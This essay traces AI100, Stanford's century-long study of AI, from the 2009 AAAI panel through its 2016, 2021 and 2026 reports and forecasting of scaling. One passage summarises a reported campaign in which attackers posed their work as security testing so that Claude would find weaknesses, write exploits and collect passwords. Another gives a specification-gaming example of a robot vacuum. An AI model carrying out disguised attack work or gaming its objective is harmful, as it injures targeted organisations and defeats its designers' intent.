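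Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. This weakens the panel's main argument, which relied on the steady pace of progress, because that pace changed within a few years for reasons few in the field foresaw.

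Grosz, another member of the panel, summarised its findings in 2015 when she introduced AI100, the Stanford study that grew out of it. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz (2015) listed "criminal AI" and technical surprises, with deep learning as the example, and mentioned that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. The interim report does not discuss deep learning, so the example may partly reflect hindsight.

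The same year, researchers took up the panel's request for work on verification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cited the panel as a forerunner and described their own paper as a natural continuation of such efforts. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. The paper divides the technical problem into four parts:

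- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
- **Security:** preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

As with Mackworth's football robot, a proof does not ensure safety if its assumptions about the surroundings are false or if the designer chose the wrong requirements. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. It would meet its specification, but the designer should have specified a clean floor instead.

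Machines that redesign themselves are even harder to verify. Russell and colleagues pointed out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that another system much like itself is reliable. A machine required to prove its successor safe before switching it on would run into this difficulty, so verification alone was no easy answer to an intelligence explosion.

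They also answered the panel's point about low likelihood. People insure their homes against fire although most homes never burn down, and a modest amount of safety research likewise needs only a risk that is not negligible. Few researchers, they wrote, would say with great confidence that the chance of machines surpassing people at most mental tasks was negligible. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument shows that the panel could have been right about the odds and still have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. But it justifies early research only if that research is likely to help, which is uncertain when nobody knows how the eventual machines will work.

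### The panel's judgements in 2026

The warning about malicious use has held up best. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords, and Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in only for a few important decisions. The attackers had presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. The panel imagined something similar in 2009, though with a specially built virus rather than a general-purpose commercial product. The operation also counts against Dietterich's expectation that people would give AI very little permission to act.

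The panel's judgement on an intelligence explosion is harder to test. Neither an explosion nor a large-scale loss of control has happened in the 17 years since, which fits the panel's scepticism. But the panel gave no dates or probabilities, so this does not show whether it was right about the longer term. People now converse easily with computers, which was the first of McAllester's two milestones, but the second, the chain reaction, has not happened.

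## The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2014 to 2026

The 2009 panel produced a short interim report and a long list of subjects for further study. Horvitz decided that those subjects needed an institution that would keep returning to them, and in 2014 Stanford University agreed to host one for a hundred years. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has since published reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The 2016 panel found no imminent threat to humankind from AI, but the 2026 panel wrote that risks once regarded as science fiction were emerging.

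### From one panel to a century

In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that framed the study, Horvitz (2014) wanted to go beyond a single panel because many of the questions raised in 2009 "would not be easy to address in a single setting." A one-year panel can record what its members expect, but it disbands before anyone can check those expectations. Horvitz wanted a programme that looked far ahead and built up an archive, and one of the questions he set for it was how well people had predicted advances in AI.

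Horvitz chose a university as the most stable host. Stanford was strong in AI, and he also wanted to draw on its specialists in law, medicine, ethics, psychology and neuroscience. AAAI would have been less suitable because its presidents change every two years and new presidents don't take over their predecessors' panels. Horvitz approached colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, they accepted the proposal in June, and the university announced the study in December. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded it with a gift.

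A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the work. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, which spends about a year assessing AI and its effects on society and then publishes a report. The committee can also commission special studies between reports.

The first Standing Committee had seven members. Four were former presidents of AAAI who had served on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Alan Mackworth and Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who had led AAAI in the 1990s and became the committee's chair. The other three were Deirdre Mulligan, a specialist in privacy law at Berkeley, and two Stanford professors, Yoav Shoham and Russ Altman, who became faculty director.

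People from the 2009 panel have stayed involved in AI100. Peter Stone chaired the first Study Panel and later the Standing Committee. Sheila McIlraith, who was at Asilomar, had joined the committee by 2021, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*, and AI100 now names her as its chair. Their involvement gives the study the institutional memory it was meant to have. It also means that a fairly small group has chosen the people who judge the field. In addition, the study's founder and donor is a senior employee of Microsoft, which has a great deal at stake in AI. The separate Study Panels and the rotation of committee members offer some protection against undue influence.

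### What the memo kept from 2009 and what it added

Horvitz listed eighteen topics. Several came directly from the 2009 discussions, including privacy, legal liability, "criminal AI", the verification of safe behaviour, and the handover of control between people and machines. To illustrate the handover, he cited China Airlines flight 006. The autopilot on that 1985 flight masked the effects of a failing engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the jumbo jet fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

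The list also drew on his 2008 address on AI in the open world. Under safety, he asked whether a machine could recognise that it did not know enough to act, and then ask a person for help.

Two of the memo's additions filled gaps in the interim report. One was employment, where Horvitz asked how machines that take on more sophisticated jobs would change the distribution and nature of human work. The memo also had a heading for democracy and freedom, which he had named in 2008 as a responsibility of researchers. He noted reports that election campaigns in the United States had already used machine learning to influence voters, and he asked what would happen to freedom of thought if systems could learn to persuade people without their noticing.

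Another new topic in the memo was delay in using AI. Horvitz thought hospitals' slow adoption of existing AI methods was causing unnecessary deaths, and he expected such missed opportunities to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

He asked whether people could lose control of AI, how that might happen, and what they could do beforehand to make it less likely. He allowed that it could happen through a sudden "singularity" or a "slow, insidious course of refinement". He wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and thought studies could reduce them either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to prevent them.

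That is more open than the 2009 panel's plan to tell the public about the low likelihood of radical outcomes. But both of Horvitz's routes lead to less anxiety. He did not mention that a study might find the danger larger than researchers had believed, in which case the public ought to worry more. Elsewhere in the memo he asked whether premature fear could slow or stop valuable research, so he saw alarm itself as one of the risks.

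### The first two reports

AI100's reports so far are *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) and *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* (2026). The first two are now mainly useful as a record of what experts thought at the time.

| Year | Chair | Panel size | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Peter Stone, University of Texas at Austin | 17 | Eight areas of life in a typical North American city, up to 2030 |
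| 2021 | Michael Littman, Brown University | 17 | Twelve standing questions, plus two questions from workshops |
| 2026 | Michael Wooldridge, University of Oxford | 12 | Twelve standing questions, plus two "deep dives" |

Stone's panel looked at transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. It did not cover warfare, which had been on Horvitz's list. The panel expected transport to be one of the first areas where the public would have to trust an AI system with their lives. It thought AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and it worried about who would share in the gains. It advised governments to acquire technical expertise and to remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy. The panel thought a general law on AI would be misguided, because nobody could define AI clearly and the risks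 varied so much between uses.

The first panel worked to a shortened schedule and consisted mostly of computer scientists. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021) that the first report had drawn some criticism for not including enough perspectives. Stone said in the same article that Littman had been the committee's first choice, partly for his ability to reconcile different views. The 2021 panel included the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the sociologist Karen Levy and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. The author list Smith published on the news site AIhub also includes Craig Boutilier, who had been at Asilomar, and Julie Shah, who had served on the 2016 panel.

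The important innovation of 2021 was a set of questions that every later panel is supposed to answer anew. They cover, among other things, the most important advances in AI, the prospects for more general AI, what governments should do, the most promising opportunities and the most pressing dangers.

In Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence*, Littman said that in the five years to 2021 AI had moved from research laboratories into society, where it affected people's lives. The panel thought the field was still far from fully general AI, and that AI's economic significance had so far been smaller than both optimists and pessimists had expected. Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2009 and 2016 panels, told the French trade publication ActuIA that the panel might have underestimated AI's economic significance, because companies such as Apple and Amazon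 often sell AI as one component of another product.

### The 2026 report

Wooldridge's panel published its report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's twelve takeaways, beginning with "scaling", which means building AI systems with ever more computing power and data. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. It compares AI with the World Wide Web as a disruptive technology, and says AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had thought were beyond its reach. In science, it cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and says research now takes less time.

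The panel's economic takeaways are less positive. Investment in data centres and chips is unprecedented in scale and speed. It is propping up parts of the US economy, feeding fears of a bubble, and straining supplies of energy and fresh water. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) cites the panel's figure that the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of US stock market gains in 2025. Yet the panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that it could find no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

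Both can be true, because building a data centre adds to spending at once, while the return depends on how customers later use it. The verdict also resembles the one from 2021, although AI had changed enormously in between. The standing questions are meant to make such comparisons possible.

Several takeaways concern power. A small number of US and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced development. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and agree on little. AI is reshaping billions of lives, but the public has had hardly any say in how companies develop and deploy it. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) summarises a Financial Times article that reported the authors' view that deploying AI is a collective choice and not something technology makes inevitable. Constantin reported that American voters did get a say on AI data centres in the week before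 publication, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The membership was international. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, named three authors who work in Germany, and the organisers arranged a public discussion in Bonn nine days after publication. The 2016 panel had limited its study to a North American city.

### Three verdicts on danger

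The 2016 panel was the most reassuring. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intentions, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. The word "imminent" makes the finding hard for later events to refute, but the panel gave no date for "near future". If the phrase covers the period up to 2030, the year in the report's title, the prediction applies for four more years and already looks less secure than it did.

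By 2021 the question had become which dangers were most pressing. Littman's panel ranked techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any problem when it is only a tool, near the top. It also discussed disinformation, the use of statistical predictions in criminal justice, and discrimination in medicine. All of these harms come from people trusting a system too much or using it badly. The panel did not include machines escaping control among its main dangers.

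In 2026, the panel's takeaway on cybersecurity is that people are abusing AI to attack computers and that powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm in the real world. The panel says military AI, hypothetical not long ago, has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". Fabricated images, audio and video have ended the assumption that a recording is trustworthy evidence, which bears out Horvitz's early concern about hidden persuasion.

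The tenth takeaway is the sharpest break with 2016. The panel says that risks people used to regard as "pure science fiction" are "now emerging", and that older ethical problems need more attention than before. "Emerging" is weaker than "imminent", and the panel doesn't name the risks in the takeaway or say how probable they are. Its position is still far from that of 2009, when most panelists regarded such warnings as alarmist. Wooldridge's panel also didn't choose between the new risks and the older problems, although critics of the long-term debate have often complained that it draws attention away from harms happening now.

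### Why the insiders underestimated scaling

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* presented the "insider's" perspective of its authors and the plan to repeat the exercise every five years as the two features that made the AI100 study unique. The third report has created some tension between the two. Wooldridge presented it at Stanford on 18 November 2026, and Stanford HAI's announcement said the talk would close by asking why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would take the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. In 2021 the transformer was four years old, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had already shown what a large one could do.

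The insiders had seen the technology but misjudged how much further the same approach would take it. The 2009 panelists had made a similar error when they expected the field's slow, steady pace to continue, a few years before deep learning changed it.

Other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

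This gives some support to AI100's use of experts, since it suggests that replacing them with professional forecasters would have made the reports worse. But Todd examined a period of very fast progress, in which anyone who tended to be optimistic would have scored well, and the same people might do badly if progress slowed. The evidence also does not cover 2021, when the second panel was writing.

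Wooldridge's panel wrote that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be, and that if the pace continues, the next five years should surprise everyone just as much.

### Is five years too long?

The obvious complaint about AI100 is that it reports too rarely. The second report appeared in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public, so for four years the study's latest full assessment predated ChatGPT. The 2026 panel partly conceded the point, writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

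The first takeaway, that scaling is running into limits, could soon be out of date. According to Constantin, new high-quality data is running short and computing for the most advanced models costs too much, so the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer.

The cost of computing matters because of how scaling works. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

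Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers add computing power. Each further improvement takes more computing power than the last. To use invented numbers, suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 10 percent.

- The first tenfold increase takes the loss from 2.00 to 1.80, a fall of 0.20.
- The second takes it from 1.80 to 1.62, a fall of 0.18.
- The third takes it from 1.62 to about 1.46, a fall of 0.16.

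A company that increased its computing tenfold at regular intervals would therefore see progress slow down, unless it also found better algorithms.

The panel expects part of the next advance to come from better algorithms, but nobody knows how quickly they will arrive. If they arrive quickly, a reader who took the first takeaway to mean that progress would slow could be misled for years before the next panel corrects that impression.

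The best defence of AI100's infrequent reports is that their value should come from asking the same questions for decades, so that a reader in 2051 can see how the answers changed and which fears proved justified. A panel that reported every few months would also have little time to reflect, and its members have their own research to do. This argument is reasonable but mostly untested so far, because the standing questions date only from 2021 and there are only two sets of answers to compare. The panels also change. Toby Walsh sat on both of the last two, but many of his colleagues were new, so a different answer may reflect the change in members as much as changes in the world.

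The other reply is that AI100 has already produced something faster, the AI Index, which is a statistical survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the index as "conceived within" AI100. The index first appeared in 2017 and is now an independent project at the same Stanford institute that runs AI100. The 2026 edition is the ninth, and it covers technical performance, the economy, medicine, education, policy and public opinion, among other subjects.

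The Index provides recent figures, so the five-year reports have much less need to supply them, but it is a weaker substitute for the reports' judgement. Statistics can show how quickly test scores or investment are rising, but somebody still has to decide whether a danger has become serious, and AI100 asks a panel to do that only twice a decade. Under Horvitz's memo, the Standing Committee may call a special study whenever it sees the need. Otherwise, the next full report is due in 2031.
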